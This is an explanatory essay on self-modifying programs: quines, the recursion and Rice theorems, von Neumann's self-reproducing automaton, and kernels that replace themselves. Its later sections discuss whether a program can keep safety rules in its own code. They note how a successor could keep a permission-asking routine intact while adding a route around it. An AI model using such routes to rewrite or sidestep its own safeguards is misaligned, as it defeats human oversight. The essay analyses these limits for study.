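# How self-modifying programs decide which of their own code to keep, and what they cannot decide

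## How a program can contain and use its own description

A self-modifying program changes its own code, either in place while it runs or by writing a new program that takes over. Polymorphic viruses do this only to look different to virus scanners. Some agents built on large language models rewrite the code around the model (its prompts, its tools, the loop that calls it) to try to do better at a task. Theorists have also described machines, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, that may rewrite any part of themselves once they have proved that the rewrite is useful. All of these programs must select which parts of their current code go into the next version.

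A program of ten thousand lines that is about to write its replacement can copy, alter or drop each line. Most lines do the program's ordinary work, but a few do the copying, and a mistake in those few can leave the next version unable to write its own replacement. Researchers have proposed several rules for making these choices: leave the copying code alone, keep whatever makes the new version the same program, change only what a proof has shown to be better, or try each change on a limited set of tests. These rules all assume that the program has access to its own text, and are all limited by the difficulty of predicting what that text will do when run. Both issues go back to the computability theory of the 1930s.

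### Programs as numbers

A program's text is a finite string of characters, so it can be encoded as a whole number, called the program's index. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models a self-improving agent as an index p. An agent here is any runnable package, such as a trained model plus the code that runs it. A proposed update is another index q, and self-modification means replacing p with q, which is then the successor of p.

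The symbol φ_p stands for the function that program p computes. It is a partial function because p may run forever on some inputs, where φ_p has no value. The sign ≃ between two expressions means that both have the same value or that neither has one. A program that keeps modifying itself gives a sequence of programs, each of which outputs the text of the next when run. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) writes this sequence as S0, S1, S2 and so on.

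A program's text is distinct from the function it computes. Each computable function has infinitely many indices, because a programmer can always pad a program with steps that add and then subtract some number m (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Recursive Functions*). So two successors can differ on every line and still compute the same function.

### Why a text cannot simply include itself

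A program cannot hold its own text as a pasted copy alongside other code, because it would have to be longer than itself. If a text of 500 characters contained a complete copy of itself plus at least one further character, it would be at least 501 characters long. Printing the text from a quoted string has the same problem. The program `print('hello')` is fourteen characters long but outputs only five. To output the missing nine, it needs a longer string, which makes the program longer, and so on without end.

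On an ordinary computer a program can of course open its own source file. That works as long as the file is still there, the operating system allows access and the file matches the code that is actually running. It also leaves open whether a program could manage without such help. It could. A quine is a program that outputs its own source code without reading it from outside. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in honour of the philosopher W. V. Quine. The teaching page *Quine Programs* has examples in more than a dozen languages, and this is its Python one:

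```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The semicolon in the middle separates two statements.

1. The statement `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'` stores a string of sixteen characters under the name s. Nothing in the string runs yet. To Python it is just text between quotation marks.
2. The statement `print(s%s)` uses that string twice. Python's `%` operator takes a template on its left and fills its gaps with whatever stands on its right, and here the same string stands on both sides.
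3. Python copies the template's opening characters, `s=`, to the output as they are.
4. At `%r` it inserts the string on the right in the notation a programmer would use to type it, quotation marks included. The output now reads `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)'`.
5. It copies `;print(s`, turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%` (the doubling is Python's way of marking a percent sign that is not a gap), and copies `s)`.

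The result is the original 31-character line. Python's `print` adds a line break, so the source file has to end with one too.

The string avoids the length problem by containing a two-character gap where a copy of itself belongs, instead of the copy. The program uses the string both as instructions for laying out its text and as plain data to fill the gap. John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton of the 1940s is similarly divided into a machine and a tape that describes it.

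A quine that only prints itself is a curiosity. It becomes a model of self-modification once it has something to carry:

```
n=7;s='n=%r;s=%r;print(s%%(n,s))';print(s%(n,s))
```

The template now has two gaps, one for n and one for s, and the program again prints itself exactly. The value of n plays no part in the copying. It is a payload, a part that the copying code carries along and may change freely. Anyone can replace 7 by 12, or by a quoted string holding a thousand lines of other code, and the line still reproduces itself (provided the string is in the notation that Python itself would print). One small edit then gives a program that writes a successor different from itself:

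```
n=7;s='n=%r;s=%r;print(s%%(n+1,s))';print(s%(n+1,s))
```

Its output is the same line with 8 in place of 7, and the output of that line has 9.

Edits elsewhere in a quine can be lost or can stop it from reproducing. A comment added after the last bracket of the first example disappears from the output, because the program rebuilds its text from the string, which doesn't contain the comment. An edit inside the string does reach the next generation, even if it is harmful. Suppose a programmer deletes the word `print` from inside the string but leaves it in the live statement. The program still runs and writes a successor, which runs without error but prints nothing, so there is no third program. Testing only whether the first program produces output would not reveal the fault.

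### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that programs can contain and use their own descriptions even in languages without Python's template operator. He needed only the s-m-n theorem. It states that a mechanical procedure can take the text of a program with several inputs, together with values for the first few, and return the text of a program that takes only the remaining inputs and behaves as the original would with those values filled in. For a program t with two inputs, S(t, y) is the text that results from fixing the first input at y. If q = S(t, y), then φ_q(x) ≃ φ_t(y, x).

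In Python, the procedure does little more than put a line such as `y=5` at the top of a program. S always finishes, even when t itself would run forever, because it only edits text and never runs it. Moser and colleagues stress this point when they use the theorem.

By the recursion theorem, for any computable function f of two inputs, possibly undefined in places, there is a program z such that φ_z(x) ≃ f(z, x) for every x. In other words, if something can be computed from a program's text and an input, some program computes it from its own text and the input. The proof takes four steps.

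1. Take the function that turns a pair t, x into f(S(t, t), x). It is computable, since S and f are.
2. So some program computes it. Call that program e. Then φ_e(t, x) ≃ f(S(t, t), x) for all t and x.
3. Let z = S(e, e), the program e with its own text filled in as first input.
4. Then φ_z(x) ≃ φ_e(e, x) by the s-m-n theorem, and φ_e(e, x) ≃ f(S(e, e), x) by step 2. Since S(e, e) is z, the last expression is f(z, x).

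Step 3 does the same thing as `s%s`. The program e has a gap for a text, and S fills it with the text of e. If f(z, x) = z, the resulting program outputs its own text on every input, which makes it a quine.

In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (2010), the logician Yiannis Moschovakis admits that the theorem's proof has always looked too short and too tricky. He reports that when Kleene's students asked him how he had found it, Kleene answered, perhaps not seriously, that he had just fiddled around with the s-m-n property. The original publication gives the theorem no title and proves it in two lines.

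Hartley Rogers later gave the theorem another form, which is the one papers on self-improvement mostly quote. Let m be any computable editing rule that turns every program text into another program text. Then there is a program p such that p and m(p) compute the same function. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) derives this briefly from Kleene's form by letting p be the program that works out m(p) from its own text and then runs the result on its input. The program p need not be useful. For example, if m changes each program so that it adds 1 to its original answer, p can never give an answer, because no number equals itself plus 1. Still, the theorem limits self-improvement, because no computable editing rule changes the behaviour of every program. Any such rule offered as a universal improver leaves at least one program behaving as it did before.

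The difference between Rogers's form and Kleene's matters when a program is meant to write its successor. Zhang and colleagues start from an editing rule m that simulates a program's text for a limited number of steps, scores the outcome and changes the text accordingly. They then apply Rogers's form to obtain a program ω that behaves like its own edited version. But their sequence S0, S1, S2 needs a program that *outputs* its edited version, and their equation, taken literally, does not give that. Kleene's form, with f(z, x) = m(z), does give a program z whose output is m(z), its own text after editing. Any computable editing rule can therefore be built into a program that applies it to itself. Whether m(z) will in turn apply m to itself depends on what m does to the copying code.

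### "Obtain my own source"

The theorem lets a programmer include the instruction "obtain my own source" in an algorithm written in any general-purpose language, even if the language has no command for it. Fenner points out that a machine does not start with its own description on its tape. It first constructs the description, as the quine does, and then begins the task.

A program that can obtain its own text can use it in simple ways. One such program accepts its own text as input and rejects every other text. Another runs itself on a smaller input, which is ordinary recursion. To compute the factorial of n, it obtains its source, runs it on n − 1, and multiplies the result by n. A program that runs its source on the same input never finishes, because each simulated copy starts by simulating another. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by stopping the simulation after a set number of steps.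 They call the result introspection, a word they take from a textbook by Nigel Cutland. Fenner writes that the theorem makes machines "self-aware", in a sense that includes a program that only compares its input with one stored string, so the word should not be taken to imply much here.

A program's access to its own source can also be used to prove impossibility results, one of which bears directly on what code to keep. A program about to write its successor might want to drop everything it does not need, leaving the shortest program that does the same job. Fenner shows that no general procedure can turn every program into a shortest equivalent one. If such a procedure existed, we could build a program R that works in three steps.

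1. R obtains its own source and measures its length.
2. R applies the procedure to one text after another until the result is a program M longer than R. It must find one sooner or later, because there are infinitely many different functions to compute and only finitely many short programs.
3. R runs M on its own input.

Then R does what M does but is shorter, which contradicts the assumption that M is a shortest program for its job. The supposed procedure therefore does not exist. An exercise in Fenner's notes extends the result to procedures that only have to produce a program no longer than the square of the shortest length. Redundant code can still be removed in many cases, but no procedure is guaranteed to remove all of it from every program.

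### Doing the opposite

The best-known proof of this kind concerns halting. A halting decider would be a program H that takes a program's text and an input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program halts on that input. For any candidate H, we can write the following program R.

1. On input x, obtain own source r.
2. Run H on r and x.
3. If the answer is "halts", loop forever. If the answer is "does not halt", stop.

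R runs forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". H is wrong about R either way, so no candidate is a decider. Fenner applies the same argument to the question of whether a machine accepts its input. The proof also shows how to construct, from each candidate, a specific program on which that candidate fails. It does not show how often H fails, and H could be right about every program that anyone has had reason to write.

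The method is called diagonalisation. It applies a procedure to that procedure's own description to build an object that differs from, or refers to, itself. The name comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each input, where each cell holds the program's output on that input. The diagonal cells show each program running on its own index. The function d(x) is defined as the output of program x on input x, plus 1. If every program halted on every input, d would have a value everywhere, and since d is computable, it would be some program j in the table. Then d(j) would equal d(j) + 1, which is impossible.

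Self-modification can be confined to a language in which every program halts. One such language consists of the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a programmer can write with loops whose length is fixed before they start. But the diagonal argument shows that no program in such a language can interpret all the others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The s-m-n theorem and the version of Kleene's proof given above still hold, because neither needs an interpreter. So a program in such a language can hold and edit its own text, but it cannot test every successor it might write by running it.

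### What a text shows and what it does

Halting is one of many semantic properties of programs, which depend only on what a program computes. If programs p and q compute the same function (φ_p = φ_q), then either both have a given semantic property or neither does. Another example is "outputs 1 when given 0". A syntactic property, such as "contains the word `print`", depends on the program's text, and a procedure can check it by reading that text. Padding a program with code that has no effect can change its syntactic properties but not its semantic ones.

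Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, is that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program text and always answer correctly whether the program has the property. The recursion theorem allows a proof almost identical to the halting argument. Suppose D is such a procedure, and pick a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it. Let R be a program that obtains its own source and runs D on it. If D answers "yes", R then behaves like b, and if D answers "no", R behaves like a. So R lacks the property exactly when D answers that R has it.

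A ten-line script can check whether any program's text contains the word `print`, but by Rice's theorem no script, however long, can tell for every program whether it outputs 1 on input 0. Whether a program outputs 1 on input 0 within a thousand steps is decidable, by running it for a thousand steps. Rice's theorem does not apply to this property because two programs that compute the same function may take different numbers of steps. The theorem also allows procedures that sometimes answer "don't know" and procedures that handle only a restricted class of programs, and compilers rely on both. But the designer of a self-modifying program most wants to know whether a proposed successor will do its job properly, and that is usually a semantic property.

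### The same construction for sentences

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves, as programs can, once each formula has a code number, just as each program has an index. Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let B(x) be any formula with one gap, x, for a number. According to the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G such that T proves "G if and only if B(⌜G⌝)", where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G. Informally, G states that G itself has property B.

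The proof closely follows that of the recursion theorem. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence formed by putting n into the gap in the formula with code number n. This is the counterpart of S(t, t) for formulas. Let A(x) be the formula B(d(x)), let a be its code number, and let G be A(a). Then G amounts to B(d(a)), and d(a) is the code number of A(a), which is G.

Kurt Gödel used a sentence of this kind in 1931, with "has no proof in T" as the property B. Löb's theorem, which limits how far a theory can prove that its own proofs are correct, uses the lemma with a different B. Fenner gives a short version of Gödel's result for programs. Let R be a program that obtains its own source code, searches through all the proofs of some formal system for a proof that R never halts, and halts if it finds one. If the system proves only true statements, it contains no proof that R never halts, because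 R would find that proof and halt, making the statement false. R therefore never halts, but the system cannot prove this, even though R has its complete source code and unlimited time to search.

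## Keeping the code that does the copying

The simplest rule for a self-modifying program is to leave its copying code unchanged and edit only the other material that code copies. The copying code, called the kernel, reads the program's description, makes the edits and writes the successor. In the quine that carried the number 7, everything except the 7 was part of the kernel. John von Neumann worked out a similar division in the late 1940s for machines that build other machines, and he also considered what happens when a change affects the copying machinery itself.

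### Von Neumann's automaton

Von Neumann was puzzled that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves and, over the course of evolution, more complicated ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another needs a complete description of it as well as rules for building it, so each generation of machines would be expected to be simpler than the last. He outlined a solution in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and returned to it in his 1949 Illinois lectures, which Arthur Burks edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

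The automaton floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. It has three units and carries a description that works like a punched tape.

- The constructor A takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X from the loose parts. It uses up the description as it goes.
- The copier B takes a description and turns it into two copies. It does not act on what the description contains.
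- The controller C first has B copy the description, then has A build X from one of the copies. It attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the new machine loose.

If X is the machine A + B + C itself, the automaton builds another A + B + C with a description of itself attached. This is not circular, because von Neumann defined the three units for an arbitrary X before substituting A + B + C for X. Burks points out that if B makes only two copies of the description, the parent uses up one and passes the other to its offspring, so it cannot reproduce a second time. If B makes three copies, parent and offspring each end up with a description.

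Von Neumann had a practical reason for copying a description instead of the machine. The copier, B, has to probe each part of a structure and observe how it reacts. Probing a working machine could set off its parts and change what B is trying to copy, but probing a description leaves it unchanged.

He then added a fourth unit D, which can be any machine, and asked what a random change to a single element would do. A change in the working A, B or C usually stops the automaton from reproducing properly. For example, the controller may no longer start the copier at the right time. If the change is in the description of A, B or C, the automaton still builds an offspring, but the offspring is sterile. A change in the description of D produces an offspring with a different unit, D′, which it passes on to its own descendants. The design also implies that a change to the working D, with the description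 left intact, disappears in the next generation, as a comment at the end of a quine does.

Von Neumann qualified his claim that damage to the core units produces sterile or lethal variants. He wrote "as a rule" in 1948 and "usually" in 1949, and in a manuscript of 1952–53 he called the altered successor "presumably sterile". Zhang and colleagues retell the claim without these qualifications, which matter because a change that replaces one part of the copier with another that does the same job leaves the line fertile, and the descendants inherit the new copier. Random changes will rarely do this, but deliberate ones might. In the same manuscript, von Neumann saw no difficulty in building automata that alter their own descriptions in response to outside stimuli, including the part that describes the constructor, copier and controller, though he added that the idea needed a great deal more analysis.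 Burks found no sign that he worked on the manuscript after 1953.

Von Neumann wanted the word "self-reproduction" to imply that offspring can inherit changes, since otherwise a growing crystal would qualify. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) uses "self-replication" for exact copying and "self-reproduction" for copying with heritable variation. It credits evoloops, published in 1999, as the first self-reproducing patterns on a grid of simple cells to evolve by variation and natural selection.

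### A kernel that edits its own program

Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's design to programs that edit themselves on purpose. The text of such a program e is a description φ(H) followed by a body H: e = φ(H) ∥ H, where ∥ joins two pieces of text. The body holds all the working code and has three parts.

- The kernel K recovers the program's own source, simulates it and supervises the whole process.
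- The parameter block holds the settings: a modifier M, an evaluator V, a time limit T and an entry pointer ℓ, which marks the place where execution starts.
- The payload P is any further text, with no fixed role.

In each generation, the kernel decodes the description, reconstructs the complete source, simulates it for at most T steps, and records the run. The evaluator V turns the record into a verdict, which may be a score or an accept or reject, so the evaluator can serve as an acceptance test. The modifier M receives the verdict together with the source and outputs the successor. If f_T stands for the simulation, the successor is e′ = M(V(f_T(e))). The program finishes writing e′ before e′ starts to run.

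An edit made in this way changes the body first, and the modifier then computes a new description from the edited body, so the two halves always match. An edit that breaks the kernel therefore makes the next program fail, whereas the damage stayed hidden for a generation in the quine whose string had lost the word `print`.

The persistence lemma of Zhang and colleagues is the main argument for leaving the kernel alone. If a working self-modifier edits only its payload, or replaces M, V and T with a new modifier, evaluator and time limit, then its successor is also a working self-modifier, provided that the new modifier and evaluator finish on every input. This is because the edit leaves the kernel unchanged, so the kernel decodes the new description correctly, recovers the new source, and runs the same cycle with the new settings. The recursion theorem is needed only to obtain the first such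 program.

The lemma requires a modifier that finishes on every input. This is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can check it for every candidate modifier. A program can avoid this problem by taking its modifiers only from a language in which every program halts. The lemma also covers only one generation. A successor whose modifier ignores its input and always outputs `print('hello')` still counts as a working self-modifier, because it completes the cycle and writes a successor of its own. But that next program only prints a greeting and writes no successor. The line continues only if every modifier leaves the kernel intact.

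Zhang and colleagues also argue that a self-contained program must have this structure if it can make every possible edit to itself. A program that can make an empty edit can output its own complete text, and like a quine, it must assemble that text from a stored description and code that expands it. This is plausible for any program that prints itself without outside help. But their definition also requires that the program be able to write any content anywhere in its source and still have the same ability afterwards. No program can do this, because one possible edit erases the entire source.

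### Replacing the kernel

A program that never changes its kernel keeps any faults the kernel has. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a three-step handoff to a new kernel, K′.

1. Install: write the code of K′ into the payload, where it is only data.
2. Delegate: change the entry pointer so that the next program starts in K′. The old kernel is now data.
3. Rewrite: let K′ overwrite the old kernel.

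A single line of Python can do all of this. It has no simulator or evaluator, only a kernel, a pointer and a list of edits:

```
k=["exec(m.pop(0));print('k=%r;p=%r;m=%r;exec(k[p])'%(k,p,m))", ''];p=0;m=["k[1]='m and '+k[0]", 'p=1', "k[0]=''"];exec(k[p])
```

The variable k has two slots. Slot 0 contains the kernel K as a string, and slot 1 is empty. The number p is the entry pointer, and m is a list of three edits the program has yet to make. The last statement, `exec(k[p])`, runs the string in slot p as code. Because `exec` runs stored text directly, this program does not need a description separate from its body.

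When K runs, it takes the first edit off the list, carries it out, and prints the text of the successor with the current values of k, p and m. While p is 0, slot 1 is payload, and K copies any string placed there into each successor. If the list is empty, K stops with an error. The new kernel K′ fixes this by adding `m and ` to the front of K, which makes Python skip the edit when none is left.

| Program | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Pointer | Edits left |
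|---|---|---|---|---|
| e0 | K | empty | 0 | install, delegate, rewrite |
| e1 | K | K′ | 0 | delegate, rewrite |
| e2 | K | K′ | 1 | rewrite |
| e3 | empty | K′ | 1 | none |

Each program in the table prints the one below it. The last one, e3, prints itself and can do so for ever, whereas K would have crashed at this point. The order of the edits matters. If the program moves the pointer before installing K′, the next program runs an empty slot and prints nothing. Emptying slot 0 first has the same result.

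Zhang and colleagues say that the handoff works for every candidate kernel and that each program along the way remains a working self-modifier. They base this on the persistence lemma, which covers changes to M, V and T but not to the entry pointer. Once the pointer has moved, what happens next depends on K′. If K′ were the Python statement `pass`, which does nothing, e2 would print nothing and there would be no e3. So K′ has to be a working kernel before the handoff begins, and no step of the handoff checks that it is.

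The three steps are also not always necessary. If the list m in the Python program contained only the edit `k[0]='m and '+k[0]`, the first run would print a successor with K′ already in slot 0, and that successor would copy itself from then on. One step is enough because K prints a complete new program, which runs separately. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. The handoff is useful when a program edits itself in place as it runs, because it might otherwise overwrite the instruction it is carrying out. In both cases the three-step version has a small advantage, because the old kernel stays in the text for a while and a person with access to the file could still restore it.

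### Whether a program can protect its own code

According to Zhang and colleagues, a self-modifying program can replace any of its code, even its kernel. Their completeness theorem states that for any self-modifier ω of the form they define and any source text t, some chain of successors leads from ω to t, and every program in the chain before t is a working self-modifier.

They derive a corollary from this, titled "No internal hard invariants". The theorem implies that for any region of the source that holds a safety rule, some chain of successors rewrites that region. They argue that an evaluator that vetoes such edits does not prevent this, because the evaluator's code is also in the source and some chain rewrites it too. They conclude that only a barrier outside the program, such as hardware or a runtime that the program cannot write to, can preserve the region unconditionally. They call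 human oversight a "structural necessity" for systems that approach this kind of self-modification, arguing that internal safeguards are "provably rewritable from within".

The theorem does not follow from the definitions. Under these definitions, a program stores its own modifier and evaluator, and one step of self-modification runs both on the program's own source. Both operators always finish, and the step takes no outside input, so each program has exactly one successor. There is therefore only one chain of programs starting from ω, and the definitions provide no way to choose a different modifier along it.

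A modifier that returns the source unchanged is legitimate, because it finishes on every input and, by the persistence lemma, any working self-modifier that receives it remains a working self-modifier. Zhang and colleagues use such an "identity edit" when they adapt their construction to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A program with this modifier is its own successor, so a safety rule in its source stays there through every generation.

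The theorem fails for every ω. A chain can continue only through working self-modifiers, so it stops at the first text that is not one. Since each ω has only one chain, it can reach at most one such text. For example, no ω can reach both `print('hello')` and `print('goodbye')`, because neither is a self-modifier.

The proof fails because it uses modifiers that ω may not have. It starts with a modifier that steps through all possible payloads, shorter strings before longer ones, until the payload contains t. It then switches to a modifier that outputs t whatever its input. But the payload-stepping modifier changes only the payload, so a program that has it keeps it for ever and never makes the switch. Zhang and colleagues could prove the weaker statement that for every text t, some self-modifier reaches t, namely one that already contains the modifier "output t". Their theorem claims that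 every self-modifier reaches every text.

After the proof, they remark that an evaluator restricts the chains a system actually takes but not what it could reach "in principle". This suggests they may instead have meant that the modifier can be chosen freely at each step. The theorem is true on that reading, and the proof needs only one step, which is to choose the modifier "output t". But whoever chooses it must have write access to the parameter block. The corollary then means that anyone who can write to a program's file can overwrite any part of it, including the safety rules. This is true, and it is a good reason to restrict write access, but it does not show that the program will ever do this to itself. This reading also fits badly with their own requirement, elsewhere in the paper, that a self-improving system compute each of its modifications itself.

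If the modifier can be chosen freely, the corollary shows that some program of this form can rewrite a given region. Whether a particular program will do so depends on its modifier. If the modifier only adds 1 to a number in the payload, as in the counting quine, the program would produce an endless line of different successors and keep the rest of its source without any outside barrier.

### Finding out what a program will overwrite

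For one class of self-modifying programs, anyone can work out in advance which code will survive. Reiter (1972) noted in *On Self-Modifying Programs*, a University of British Columbia report, that researchers had published very little theory on the subject, although every assembly language allowed programs to change themselves. He studied flowcharts in which some instructions overwrite other instructions' operations or change where a jump leads. The flowcharts do not specify what the ordinary operations and tests mean, so every outcome of a test counts as possible.

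One of his examples, a program of eight instructions, shows how code can protect other code in the same program. Instruction 3 performs an operation A. Instruction 1 overwrites instruction 3, and instruction 2 overwrites instruction 1. A test inside a loop determines whether instruction 1 or instruction 2 runs first. If instruction 1 runs first, the program has performed A once and never performs it again. If instruction 2 runs first, it removes the only code that could have overwritten instruction 3, so A stays in the program permanently.

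Reiter proved that every flowchart of this kind has an equivalent that does not modify itself. His method tracks the program's state, meaning the current content of each rewritable instruction and the current target of each variable jump. When two paths reach the same instruction in different states, the method makes a separate copy of that instruction for each state. There are only finitely many states, so the copying ends. The result is an ordinary flowchart, and questions such as whether it halts or whether two flowcharts are equivalent remain decidable. Because each copy has a known state, the finished graph also shows whether any path overwrites a given instruction.

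The proof still works if instructions can replace tests, erase one another or create new instructions that the program spells out in advance. It fails when a program can grow without limit. Reiter gives an example of a program that adds a copy of operation A to itself each time a test comes out true, and afterwards performs all the copies in a row. No fixed flowchart can do the same, because it would have to count to arbitrarily high numbers.

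The programs of Zhang and colleagues can grow in this way because their payload may have any length. No general procedure can tell which of their regions will survive. Let q be any program that takes no input, and consider a self-modifier with a counter in its payload. In each generation, the self-modifier runs q for as many steps as the counter shows, then raises the counter by 1. If q finishes within those steps, the self-modifier deletes region I. Every generation takes a finite time, and the self-modifier loses I if and only if q halts. A procedure that could predict whether any given self-modifier will lose I would therefore solve the halting problem.

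A designer can still write a particular program that is certain to keep I. One way is to divide the modifier into a proposer and a check. The proposer may suggest any text as the next program, and the kernel stops the proposer after a set number of steps. The check accepts the suggestion only if the protected regions (I, the kernel, the entry pointer and the check itself) match the current source character for character. Otherwise, it outputs the current program again. This comparison is syntactic, so the check always gives a correct answer. If one program in the line contains the protected regions, every later program does too.

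Any edit to the check must pass the check currently in force, which rejects it. This answers Zhang and colleagues' objection to safeguards of this type, that the veto disappears once the program has rewritten the evaluator. The argument does not depend on how the proposer works. In an agent built on a language model, the model may suggest a different edit each time it runs, so the program has many possible successors where the formal definition allows only one, but the check handles them all in the same way.

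The check protects only against changes that go through it. If the payload can run operating-system commands, it can edit the program's file directly. Faulty hardware or another user could also alter the program's text. Zhang and colleagues' advice to enforce safety rules from outside makes sense against these dangers, provided that the program cannot bypass the outside enforcement too. The case for their advice depends on how a particular system is set up and who can write to it, and is not strengthened by their theorem.

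A check that compares characters also preserves only the text of a rule, not its effect. In the Python example, program e2 still contains the old kernel unchanged in slot 0, but the kernel has no effect because the pointer has moved on. The same can happen to a safety rule. Suppose the protected region is a routine that asks a person for permission, and the program calls it before deleting any file. A successor could keep this routine and add a second way of deleting files that never calls it. The check would accept that successor because every protected character is still in place.

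## Keeping whatever counts as the same program

Checking protected regions character by character lets a program change only its payload. A looser rule would let it change any of its code, even the kernel, as long as the result is similar enough to count as the same program. The definition of "similar enough" determines which changes this rule allows.

### A program that rotates

In an aside in his essay *Fake Causality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky regretted that humans cannot rewrite their own code as a properly designed AI could. A sceptic in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, answered that people rewrite their own code all the time, because changes in a brain affect what it computes next. The sceptic added that machines face limits too, since a program with a fair chance of "surviving" its own modifications can realistically become only a tiny fraction of all possible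 programs.

A questioner objected that "surviving" was not well defined. Strictly speaking, a program that modifies itself replaces itself with a different program, so only programs that never self-modify survive. People usually treat sufficiently similar programs as the same one, but "sufficiently similar" is vague. The questioner then asked whether one could write a program that computes the cluster of all agents similar to it and switches to the next one, in dictionary order, every 24 hours. Such a program would eventually take every form that still counts as the same agent. The questioner expected the objection that the 24-hour rotation itself could never change, because a version without it would stop switching forever.

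The sceptic replied that nobody could write this program, because no procedure can compute the list. A limited version might be possible, but it could not make arbitrary changes to itself. The sceptic used "surviving" to mean only that the program remains executable, which an earlier comment had explained as not driving the machine into a failure state.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) uses a much stricter definition, in which an agent survives if it preserves the integrity of its code. Under this definition, the rotating program would not survive its first switch. Under the sceptic's definition, it could turn into `print('hello')` and still survive, since that program runs without failing. The questioner needed a definition between these two, and whether the list is computable depends on which one is chosen.

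### Three meanings of "similar"

Two programs might count as similar if they compute the same function. The comparison has to cover only their ordinary work, not the successors they write, because each program in the rotation writes a different one. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every text whether it does the same work as a given program p.

The rotating program needs only a list, though, and a procedure can sometimes list a collection without being able to decide what belongs to it. For example, a procedure can list all programs that halt on input 0 by running every program on that input a few steps at a time and writing down each one that stops. But no procedure can list exactly the programs that compute the same function as p. The proof is short if p answers every input with a number. Suppose a procedure L lists exactly these programs, and let R be the following program.

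1. On input x, obtain own source r.
2. Run L for x steps.
3. If r is not yet on the list, give p's answer on x. If it is, give p's answer plus 1.

If L never lists r, then R gives the same answers as p on every input, so L has missed a program that belongs on the list. If L lists r at step n, then R differs from p on input n, so L has listed a program that does not belong. The sceptic was therefore right about this meaning of "similar". The program could still manage a less ambitious rotation by adding one more useless line to itself each day. This would take it through infinitely many texts that do the same work, but not all such texts.

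Similarity could instead depend on the number of edits, so that two texts are similar if replacing a single symbol turns one into the other. In a program of 1,000 symbols drawn from an alphabet of 128, each position can hold 127 other symbols, which makes 127,000 variants. Allowing a second replacement adds about 8 billion more. A short loop can print all 127,000, so the list is computable and the sceptic's reply fails here, even though visiting them all at one switch a day would take nearly 348 years. But the number of edits is a poor guide to behaviour. One replacement turns `a+b` into `a-b`, whereas renaming a variable throughout a program can change dozens of symbols without affecting any result.

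A third option is to call two programs similar if they give the same outputs on a fixed, finite set of test inputs, each within a time limit. A procedure can check this by running both programs and stopping them when the time is up. Padding lets infinitely many texts pass, so the rotating program can't list them all before it starts, but it can go through all texts from the shortest upwards, test each one, and switch to the next that passes. This rotation is computable too, but the tests don't cover other inputs, so a program that only stores the ten expected answers would pass a set of ten tests.

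### Keeping the rotation going

The rotation continues only if each program on the list can make the next switch. A program can pass tests of its ordinary work without containing any switching code, so most programs that pass will lack it. The rotating program would turn into one of these, do its work correctly, and never switch again.

Variants that differ by one symbol can fail even sooner. If the rotating program is written in Python and ends with a closing parenthesis, the next variant in dictionary order replaces that parenthesis with an asterisk, the next character in the usual ordering. This leaves a parenthesis unclosed, so Python can't run the variant and the rotation ends at the first switch.

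So the program has to preserve more than the 24-hour period. It also needs the code that finds the next text, writes it out and starts it, which is a kernel. One might allow this code to change and admit to the list only programs whose switching code still works. But whether switching code works is a semantic property, and no procedure can check it for every candidate. The simpler solution is to leave the kernel unchanged and apply the similarity rule only to the payload. This Python line does so:

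```
i=0;L=['A', 'B', 'C'];s='i=%r;L=%r;s=%r;print(s%%((i+1)%%len(L),L,s))';print(s%((i+1)%len(L),L,s))
```

A, B and C stand for three versions of the working code, and `i` marks the version in use. Applied to numbers, Python's `%` gives the remainder after division, so `(i+1)%len(L)` moves to the next version and goes back to 0 after the last. The program prints itself with `i=1`, that program prints itself with `i=2`, and the next one prints the original. The rotation can go on forever because each program copies the list and the copying code unchanged. However, the program still has a fixed kernel, so it follows the rule that the similarity test was meant to loosen.

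### A moving reference point

The Python line also carries its list forward instead of recalculating it. According to another comment under *Fake Causality*, if the program recalculated the list from its current form, or with a different standard of similarity, it would wander through a much larger cluster of programs instead of rotating.

This does happen when programs count as similar if they differ by one symbol. Each program is similar to the one before it, but after k switches the program can differ from the original in up to k symbols, until all 1,000 have changed. If it picked each successor at random from the 127,000 variants, an average of about 630 symbols would differ from the original after 1,000 switches.

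To prevent this, the program has to keep either the original text or the finished list of variants, and pass it on unchanged. For a 1,000-symbol payload, the full list takes up 127 million symbols, while the original takes up 1,000, plus a number to record how far the rotation has got. A program can store this copy of the original without containing itself, because the copy covers only the payload.

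Drift of this kind occurs because small edits add up. If A is one edit from B, and B is one edit from C, A can be two edits from C. But if A computes the same function as B, and B the same function as C, then A computes the same function as C. This is also true of programs that give the same outputs on a fixed set of tests, so a program that relies on fixed tests can discard the original text and keep only the tests, the expected answers and the time limit. Its behaviour on other inputs can still change without limit. If the program edits the tests themselves, the reference point also starts to move again.

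### What a program can do and what it can decide

Complete control over one's own code does not contradict Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, and a program can overwrite a file without proving anything. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators, such as arms and fingers, can in principle change its own source code.

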